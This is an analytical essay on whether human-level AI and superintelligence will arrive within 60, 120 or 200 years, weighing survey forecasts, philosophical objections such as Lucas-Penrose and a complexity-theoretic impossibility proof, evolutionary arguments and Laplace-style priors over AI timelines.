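# Will human-level and superintelligent AI arrive within 60 to 200 years?

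## What the claim says

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially every intellectual task at least as well as a human can. Superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field. Researchers have worked toward human-level AI since the 1950s. For about as long, they have argued over whether either will arrive, when human-level AI might, and how soon superintelligence would follow.

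One answer is that superintelligence is likely within about 120 years and human-level AI within about 200, and that it could plausibly come within 60. The case rests on growing computing power and research effort, with two other routes as backups. Whole brain emulation would run a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Genetic enhancement would give the field smarter researchers.

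These horizons are long by the standards of 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organization RAND, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power now center on the 2030s, and that some heads of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Short forecasts go back at least to 1998, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

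### What counts as human-level

There is no agreed test for human-level AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) opens by saying that the field lacks clarity about how to measure general intelligence, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a long sample of rival definitions. The philosopher David Chalmers defines "AI" as at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as more intelligent than the most intelligent human. A machine could meet the first definition for years without meeting the second.

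*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which used two definitions of human-level AI that respondents could put a date on. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

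Occupations consist of tasks, so a world with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) ought to have full automation of labor (FAOL) already or be very close to it. Yet the pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they offer several guesses. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". And some may have answered about adoption, despite the instructions. The RAND review lends some support to this last guess, because its summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment,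 which the survey's wording rules out. If professional reviewers read it that way, some busy respondents probably did too.

Some forecasters have deliberately chosen different milestones. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked only about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical human, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy adopted roughly that milestone for forecasting. Such a machine should arrive sooner than one that beats everyone at everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition that is harder to meet in one respect and easier in others. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it need not do physical work and may cost up to five times as much as the human.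 A machine that could do all human work at twice the wage would meet this cost condition but fail the HLMI test. The median expert on that panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. That year is close to the HLMI survey's 2047, although the two surveys define the AI differently.

The long-run claim is about the year in which some system, somewhere, can first do the work. Sarma and colleagues separate the existence of a capability from its deployment and its effects on society, and they note that productivity gains from electricity in American factories lagged adoption by two to four decades. An engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

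Definitions of superintelligence also vary. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) follows Bostrom in reserving the word for systems vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects, including novel writing and persuasion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, requires a system to be more capable than large organizations of humans. A system could therefore far surpass every individual expert and meet Bostrom's definition, but fall short of DeepMind's because a large organization could still match it.

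### Sixty, 120 and 200 years from now

Counted from 2026, the horizons fall in 2086, 2146 and 2226. The wording attached to these dates matters more than the dates themselves.

"Possible by 2086" is a weak claim. A 10% chance would satisfy it, and if AI hadn't reached these levels by then, that would be little evidence against it. "Likely by 2146" means the chance is above 50%. "Almost certain by 2226" is a much stronger claim, because it allows perhaps a 5% chance that something, such as war or prohibition, prevents this over the next two centuries. Other people might choose thresholds other than 10%, 50% and 95%, but the claim can't be tested without some such numbers.

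One person can hold all three kinds of belief at once. For example, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* in 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of developing AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did: more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These are three points on a single timeline, which in this field means a probability distribution over the year of arrival.

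### The later date belongs to the easier goal

In the long-run claim, human-level AI has the later date, which looks backward. A superintelligence can do whatever human-level AI can do. On the day the first superintelligence exists, human-level AI exists too, if it didn't already. So for any year *t*:

P(human-level AI by *t*) ≥ P(superintelligence by *t*)

If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2146, then human-level AI has at least a 50% chance of arriving by then too, so its median year (the year by which its chance reaches 50%) cannot be 2226. The statement "human-level AI is likely by 2226" would still be true, but it would add nothing to the superintelligence forecast.

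The two dates make sense together if they carry different degrees of confidence: superintelligence is *likely* by 2146, and human-level AI is *almost certain* by 2226. They also make sense if they come from separate estimates, made by different people or in answer to different questions. Such estimates can each be honest and still conflict, as the HLMI and FAOL forecasts show. A 120-year figure also appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), where researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance of automating all human jobs in that time. That forecast is about human-level work, so it doesn't support a date for superintelligence.

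Under some definitions, superintelligence could also arrive before HLMI. If HLMI requires *every* task, including physical ones, while superintelligence requires only *practically* every field, a single task that machines can't do, such as wiring a house, could delay HLMI in a world that already had a superintelligence. Most of this gap disappears if both terms cover only intellectual tasks, as they do in the definitions at the start.

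The reading by confidence is the most charitable one, and it has a precedent in Chalmers, who committed only to "within centuries". On this reading, the claim has three parts: a real chance by 2086, superintelligence more likely than not by 2146, and human-level AI almost certain by 2226. The wording doesn't specify which of the two could plausibly come within 60 years, though if superintelligence could, so could human-level AI.

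Suppose that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year, provided it has not already arrived. Forecasters call this chance the hazard rate. A 95% chance of arrival by 2226 requires a hazard rate of about 1.5% a year, which also gives a 59% chance by 2086 and 83% by 2146. So a person who calls human-level AI almost certain within 200 years should, on this assumption, think it more likely than not within 60. A hazard rate that starts low and climbs would lower the earlier figures, so anyone who considers arrival "almost certain" by 2226 but only "plausible" by 2086 has to assume a rate that rises over time.

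### Several routes, and one is enough

Confidence that superintelligence will arrive within two centuries comes mostly from there being several routes to it, any one of which would be enough. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary for an online group working through Bostrom's 2014 book, lists five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organizations. The summary adds that having several routes makes arrival more likely. The Center on Long-Term Risk applies the same reasoning to skeptics. It argues that, barring a collapse of society, someone who thinks superintelligence is highly unlikely ever to exist must be confident both that better AI software will never produce it and that brain emulation will never succeed.

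In a made-up example with two routes, software has a 50% chance of reaching human-level AI by some date and emulation has a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. Including emulation therefore adds 15 percentage points, even though it would probably fail by itself.

That sum assumes the two routes succeed or fail independently, and the total is lower if a single event could block both. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe or a worldwide ban that closes both routes. To keep their overall odds at 50% and 30%, software must have a 62.5% chance of success if no such event occurs, and emulation 37.5%. Both would then fail about 23% of the time, so at least one would work about 77% of the time. Multiplying that by the 80% chance of avoiding such an event gives a total of about 61%. If the chance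 of a shared disaster is 40%, the total drops to 55%. In the extreme case, where emulation succeeds only if software does too, the second route adds nothing and the total is 50%.

Each route also has several requirements, and needing all of them lowers its chance of success. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes emulation as needing powerful enough hardware, fine enough scanning and a good enough understanding of neuroscience. If each of these independently has a 70% chance, the route has about a 34% chance. Genetic enhancement hardly counts as a separate route, because the smarter researchers it produced would still have to build the AI by one of the others. It would improve the odds of those routes but face the same obstacles.

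*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) exemplifies the whole argument. It was written by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who then worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid because AI systems improve the next AI systems. They list what could slow progress and what could speed it up, rather than extrapolating a single trend to a date. They explicitly do not assume that Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, will continue.

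Their "speed bumps" are these:

- an end to Moore's law
- the depletion of low-hanging fruit, so that each discovery costs more effort than the last
- the collapse of society
- disinclination, where people decide not to build AI or actively stop others from doing so

Their "accelerators" are more numerous:

- more hardware
- better algorithms (in chess, the program Deep Junior played at world-champion level in 2003 with about a hundredth of the computing speed that Deep Blue had used in 1997)
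- massive datasets
- progress in psychology and neuroscience
- faster science in general, as more countries fund more researchers
- the economic incentive to replace workers with cheaper machines
- the incentive to be first, once AI looks to be within reach

The count of seven accelerators against four obstacles means little because the items differ so much in weight. A collapse of society would outweigh every accelerator on the list. Collapse and disinclination also lower the 65%, because either would stop software, emulation and genetic enhancement together. An end to Moore's law would hurt both software and emulation. The depletion of easy discoveries would have a narrower effect, since neuroscience could get stuck while machine learning continued to advance.

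The lists give the direction of each factor's effect but not its size. In the comments under Muehlhauser's *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, a newcomer to the subject could not see how "a significant probability" of AI this century followed from the section before it, and another reader asked for a probability density function instead. Both responses were reasonable, because a disjunctive argument is good at showing that something will probably happen eventually but much worse at showing when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, similarly writes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that "AGI eventually" is a rare predictable fact about the future, but that people almost never get the timing of a new technology right until it is about two years away. Supporting a date of 2086 or 2146 requires estimates of how fast each route is moving.

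### The starting point

AI in December 2026 is already well along on some of these measures. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier systems, using large amounts of computing power, have proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under an outside force. The systems have also produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. In May the evaluation group METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. DeepMind estimates that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms,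 grows about tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues still place human-level AGI in the future. They think it may arrive within a decade, but allow that the current approach may instead reach its limits by 2030.

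## Whether human-level AI can be built at all

If human-level AI can't be built, every predicted date for it and for superintelligence is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that it can. His equivalence premise is that there will be human-level AI "before long", meaning within centuries, "absent defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. Two later premises extend the argument to superintelligence.

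In 2010 Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040. His two arguments for the premise, one based on the brain and one on evolution, don't depend on those estimates, and either would be enough if sound.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers asks of a brain emulation only that it reproduce the approximate patterns of the brain's behavior. His argument has three premises:

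1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Humans will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

"Machine" here means any complex system whose parts and their interactions obey laws. Every other organ of the body appears to fit that description, and Chalmers sees no reason to exempt the brain. He argues that we could emulate it because computers can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate whatever consists of them. He also points to biologists' steady progress in understanding and simulating living systems. The last premise is close to a definition, because an emulated brain would behave roughly as people do, and Chalmers counts that as intelligence.

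An emulation only has to be approximate. An emulated chess player must play the way such a player plays, but it need not choose the exact move that the original would have chosen on a given day.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York, complained that Chalmers never defined AI or its higher grades. He also complained that Chalmers gave no positive reasons for his premises and left it to critics to disprove them. *The Singularity, Again*, a reply on a philosophy blog, accuses Pigliucci of understanding the argument very poorly. Chalmers's published paper does define the terms, and it defines superintelligence, the top grade, as AI that is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

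These definitions still assume a scale on which a mouse, a human and a program all have a place, so Pigliucci had a point. His objection is a bigger problem for superintelligence than for human-level AI. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured by behavior alone, which is workable for the human level because one can list the tasks people do and check whether a machine does them equally well. The survey question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does this without mentioning intelligence. There is no such list for a mind as far above Einstein's as Einstein's is above a mouse's.

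Judging by behavior also avoids an objection from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that a perfect emulation of a brain might still lack a mind, because behavior doesn't guarantee understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but he notes that the dispute doesn't matter here. A machine that did every job would change the world just as much whether or not it understood what it was doing.

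### Gödel's theorem

Some objections, if sound, rule out human-level AI in any machine, while others rule out only one way of building it. Critics and defenders of AI both tend to blur this difference, but an objection to one approach matters less to a forecast that allows for several.

The broadest claim comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who based it in 1961 on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. He also showed how to write one such statement for each system, called its Gödel sentence, which amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove that sentence. Lucas argued that a computer program is a formal system of this kind, that a human can see that its Gödel sentence is true, and that the human mind must therefore be more than any program.

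The physicist Roger Penrose later gave the argument a tighter form, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Applied to a mathematician, it runs like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of the mathematician's reasoning.
2. The mathematician knows that this reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures the mathematician's reasoning.
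3. The mathematician therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove that sentence, so the mathematician knows something that the system misses, and the supposition was false.

The second step is the weak one. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) traces the core objection, that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either, back to Alan Turing in 1950. Gottlob Frege thought the axioms he had chosen for arithmetic were secure until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. Without a guarantee of soundness, the mathematician knows only that *if* F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. F can prove that conditional too, so the mathematician has no advantage over F.

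*Provability of Consistency (2026)* challenges Lucas's argument in a different way. It argues that the formula a system cannot prove about itself is stronger than consistency itself, and that standard arithmetic can verify its own consistency in a weaker and more natural sense. If so, the limitation Lucas relied on doesn't exist, though Turing's reply to the argument works whether or not the paper is right.

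Even a sound version of the argument would give humans an advantage over each machine only on rather special sentences, which make up very little of mathematics. In 1939 Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics (2026)* observes that programs that learn to prove theorems suggest that part of intuition can be learned, and leaves open whether all of it can. The AI systems that produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture are programs of the kind Lucas had in mind, and Gödel's theorem did not prevent them from producing it.

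Penrose holds that the brain is a physical mechanism that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that even if this is true, engineers could build devices that use the same processes. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he gave a similar answer to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, who placed humans in a class above every ordinary computer. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why people couldn't put such processes in machines if nature put them in brains.

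Human-level AI would then still be possible, but it would take longer. Engineers would first have to discover the physics and then learn to build with it, and seventy years of making digital computers faster would have helped them little. Someone who gives Penrose a 5% chance of being right should subtract most of those 5 percentage points from their estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2086.

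The remaining way to reject the first premise is to deny that the brain is wholly mechanical. This usually means a strong dualism, on which something nonphysical steers the brain and no artificial system could reproduce what it does. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism, sees little evidence for this one but doesn't think the question is settled. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete? (2026)* defends the possibility by comparing the brain to a radio. Damaging a radio distorts the music even though the radio didn't compose it, and a mental capacity may likewise depend on the brain without being fully explained by it.

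The logic is right, but the argument counts against human-level AI only if the missing ingredient affects what people can do. A machine could lack an ingredient that affects only what experience is like and still do the same work as people.

### Skills without rules, and brains too complex to model

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI for decades, objected in 1972 to a particular method of building it, though he is often listed among those who said human-level AI was impossible. AI researchers at the time mostly wrote explicit rules for manipulating symbols, and Dreyfus argued that human skill does not work that way. An experienced driver, for example, doesn't consult a rulebook at each bend. But as Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units that follows no rules a person could write down.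 His argument gives no reason to think that engineers can't build such networks. The AI of 2026 consists largely of them, so Dreyfus seems to have been right about the method, but his objection has lost most of its force as an argument against human-level AI.

Others worry that the brain is the wrong thing to copy, because intelligence also needs a body and a culture. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper describes two such commentators. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational, and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that it is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers answers that AI can have a robotic body among other intelligent systems, or that an emulation can include a simulated environment. He concedes that simulating the environment may take more resources than simulating a brain alone, but this objection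 doesn't show that human-level AI is impossible.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form a computer can run. In their view, these systems respond to context and keep changing how they work, so equations that fit them at one time later stop fitting. Landgrebe and Smith say the same problem applies to machines that learn from data, because no sample of such a system's past behavior represents what it will do next.

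The best reply is that these arguments set a higher standard than human-level AI has to meet. Weather is also a complex system, and models of it produce realistic storms even though nobody can calculate whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next year. Similarly, an emulation that came to behave differently from the person it copied could still think as well as that person. People also handle unprecedented situations imperfectly, and a human-level machine would only have to match them. It is still uncertain how much of the brain's detail matters, but that uncertainty affects when an emulation could be built, not whether designs that don't copy the brain can work.

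The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky raised a version of this objection against Chalmers, denying that computers can simulate microscopic physics arbitrarily closely. Chalmers responded by allowing more time. He called his estimates seat-of-the-pants: good simulations of individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century, another century for whatever internal structure remained, and "another century for embodiment and environmental interactions".

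Together, Chalmers's cautious assumptions put human-level AI at roughly 2300, about 74 years after the 200-year period ends in 2226. "Within centuries" can therefore mean more than 200 years, and on these assumptions the emulation argument alone can't support the claim that human-level AI is almost certain within 200 years.

### A proof that learning from people is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation, which Lucas and Penrose denied. It objects on practical grounds, offering a mathematical proof that producing a human-like program by learning from human behavior would take impossible amounts of time and data.

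The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can draw any number of samples from a distribution D, each of which pairs a situation *s* with a behavior *b* that a human might show in it. The samples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented, and a suitable program certainly exists. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

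Pr[A(*s*) ∈ B*ₛ*] ≥ |B*ₛ*|/|B| + ε(*n*)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviors, B*ₛ* is the set of behaviors that would be human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description in bits. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If four out of 100 possible behaviors would suit a situation, guessing succeeds 4% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia's probability of success may also shrink, subject to the same limit.

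Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

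Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could feed it the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. A perfect predictor exists if and only if at least one program beats chance, so this test would solve the puzzle quickly. That is supposed to be impossible, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI of the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that claims of inevitable AGI in the foreseeable future are false.

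*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap in the proof. Ingenia's method was supposed to learn from human behavior, but the proof applies it to a puzzle unrelated to humans and assumes that it will work there too. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn from every distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the scrambled output of a cryptographic hash function. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no method can do that. Human behavior is far more orderly, since a record of human chess moves, for example, has to reflect the rules.

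Guerzhoy points out that if "human behavior" is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have been doing this since 2012. The proof would imply the same about learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The mistake is to conclude that one particular problem is intractable because the general problem is, like calling one sudoku unsolvable because sudoku in general is hard.

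A defender might say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so their behavior must contain some of the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that learning gets easier if the data include the written steps, and that removing them makes the problem artificial. It is also unclear whether people ever carry out *arbitrary* algorithms. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in leaning toward certain patterns. Networks designed for images learn images easily because they have the right bias. Children likewise learn to behave like people from a modest number of samples, with brains that evolution has prepared for the job.

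The theorem's low bar also weakens the case against human-level AI. A random string of characters is almost never a sensible answer to a question, so any decent chatbot does far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say that this holds only for simple situations and that the resources required explode as *n* grows. But the theorem doesn't specify the value of *n* at which this explosion starts, and an ordinary working day might fall well below it.

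Even if the proof were repaired, it would only be about machines that behave like humans. Human-level AI is defined as doing tasks at least as well as humans, and a machine could outperform every surgeon without behaving like any of them. The proof also would not cover an emulation made from brain scans, because a scan contains information that samples of behavior don't.

Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that nobody has proved that learning from data will reach human level. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof of inevitability, and the reply only rebuts an argument against machine learning.

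### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument is that since evolution produced human-level intelligence by a mechanical process, people can produce it too, before long. Engineers, unlike evolution, can plan and understand what they are producing. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building human-level AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

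But evolution's success in producing intelligence on Earth may have been a fluke. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares a universe where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Observers in either universe would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, so we can't tell from that fact alone which universe we are in. This is called an observer selection effect. If evolution needed that much luck, its success would be no reason to expect engineers to succeed.

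How serious this problem is depends on an unsettled dispute about what people may infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

- The *self-sampling assumption* tells you to reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Under heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. Under tails, only 1% are. So heads is 100 times as likely.
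- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence already favors worlds with more people in them. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you look at the room number, and the two effects cancel. Heads and tails come out equal.

If we accept the self-indication assumption, the evolutionary argument holds, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers. Someone who initially thought easy and hard evolution equally likely would end up considering easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. But the assumption would also require anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it, so it would be rash to base a forecast of AI on this assumption.

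Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that doesn't depend on it. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence arose in our own line of descent, but not that clever animals evolved on other branches, and several did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one, named Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are a third case. If complex learning were extremely unlikely to evolve, it would be surprising to find that it had evolved several times on one planet.

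This evidence covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. Shulman's slides on the same subject list three ways to interpret it. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The step from crow to human may be the hard one. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had an unusually extensible type of brain, which all its descendants inherited. That last possibility is hard to exclude because nervous systems of this kind arose only once. The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because humans have driven the other hominids extinct and occupied the niche.

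The timing of evolution is another clue, and at first it favors the skeptic. Earth will have been habitable for about 5.5 billion years, and intelligence took most of that time to appear. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence normally evolved quickly. On his view, Earth was probably lucky, and intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. The few planets where it does evolve must all produce it before that time runs out, so a late appearance like ours is what we would expect.

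Carter's model also limits how much luck was involved. Call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than the planet has. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* grows in proportion to *tⁿ*, so when there are many such steps, most successes come near the end of the available time. Earth had about 1.1 billion years to spare. With seven hard steps, only about one successful planet in five would have finished so early, since (4.5/5.6)⁷ is roughly 0.2, and with dozens of steps almost none would. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, and at most one in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Much of the luck may then have been in steps such as the origin of life, which engineers building AI don't have to repeat.

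Even if intelligence evolves easily, it might still be hard to engineer. One could in principle rerun evolution on a computer, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power that would take. They put the number of neurons in all the world's animals at about 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution, in one year of computing, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, so another century at that pace would only just reach the bottom of the range.

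Engineers trying to recreate evolution on computers could skip much of its waste, because most selection acted on things like immune systems and none of it was directed toward intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom can't tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and the feasibility of the approach depends on which.

Without the brute-force version, the argument rests on a general hope that people will find a shorter path to something evolution found once by blind search. That hope is reasonable, and the octopus and the crow make it more so, but it doesn't indicate when people will succeed. Chalmers accepted much of this in his 2012 reply, where he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relied mainly on the emulation argument.

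## What seventy years of trying tell us about the next two hundred

We can make a crude forecast of whether human-level AI will arrive in the next 60, 120 or 200 years from how long people have been trying to build it, ignoring how AI works. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 they have been trying for 70 years without success.

### Laplace's rule

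The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if the person knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2), so three sunrises in a row would justify 80% confidence in a fourth.

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing human-level AI, and suppose that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all the possible values of *p*, this is:

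∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

In the same way, the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing this by the first result gives the chance that the next *m* years will fail as well, given that the first *n* did: (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Subtracting that from 1 leaves the chance of success within the next *m* years:

P = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 70, the chance of human-level AI by 2086 is 60/131, or about 46%. It rises to 63% by 2146 and 74% by 2226.

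On these figures human-level AI within 60 years is easily plausible, but a 74% chance within 200 years is well short of "almost certain". Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the coming year at 1/72, or 1.4%, which is close to the constant 1.5% a year that would make arrival by 2226 95% certain. But under the rule each further failure is evidence that *p* is small, so the annual chance falls to 1/271 by the 200th year. The cumulative chance would take 1,349 years from now to reach 95%.

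### A more sensible starting guess

Someone who applied Laplace's rule in 1956 would have given AI a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. The 50% figure was too high even then, because people already knew that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, keeps the trials but lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first one. If this first-trial probability is 1/N, then after *n* failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

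1/(N + *n*/*v*)

The number *v* controls how much each failure counts. A low *v* suits someone who suspects AI is either very easy or very hard, because a few failures then make "very hard" much more likely. A high *v* suits someone who is already sure how hard it is. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With *v* = 1, multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives a formula much like Laplace's:

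P = *m*/(N + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2. For calendar years, Davidson settles on N = 300, within a preferred range of 100 to 1,000. The choice makes a large difference over the long run:

| Chance of success in the first year | By 2086 | By 2146 | By 2226 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 46% | 63% | 74% |
| 1 in 50 | 34% | 50% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 42% | 54% |
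| 1 in 300 | 14% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 16% |

If the yearly chance of success is initially put at 1 in 300, human-level AI is still less likely than not to arrive by 2226. Seventy years of failure lower that chance only to 1 in 370, because someone who expected the project to take centuries isn't surprised that it hasn't succeeded after 70 years. The low forecast comes almost entirely from the starting estimate, so it is only as good as the reasons for choosing 1 in 300.

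Those reasons come from four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AI in some respect. Davidson considers the most informative class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. A supplement, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists achievements of this general kind. Physicists didn't know about the electron in 1895 but had completed the standard model of particle physics by 1970. By 1957, biologists understood how DNA directs protein production, though in 1927 they hadn't known that it carries genetic information. The listed achievements took 78 years on average, which would suggest a chance of success between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50 in the first year of trying. The supplement lowers this to 1 in 300, partly because AGI may be an unusually ambitious goal and partly because the list contains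 only successes.

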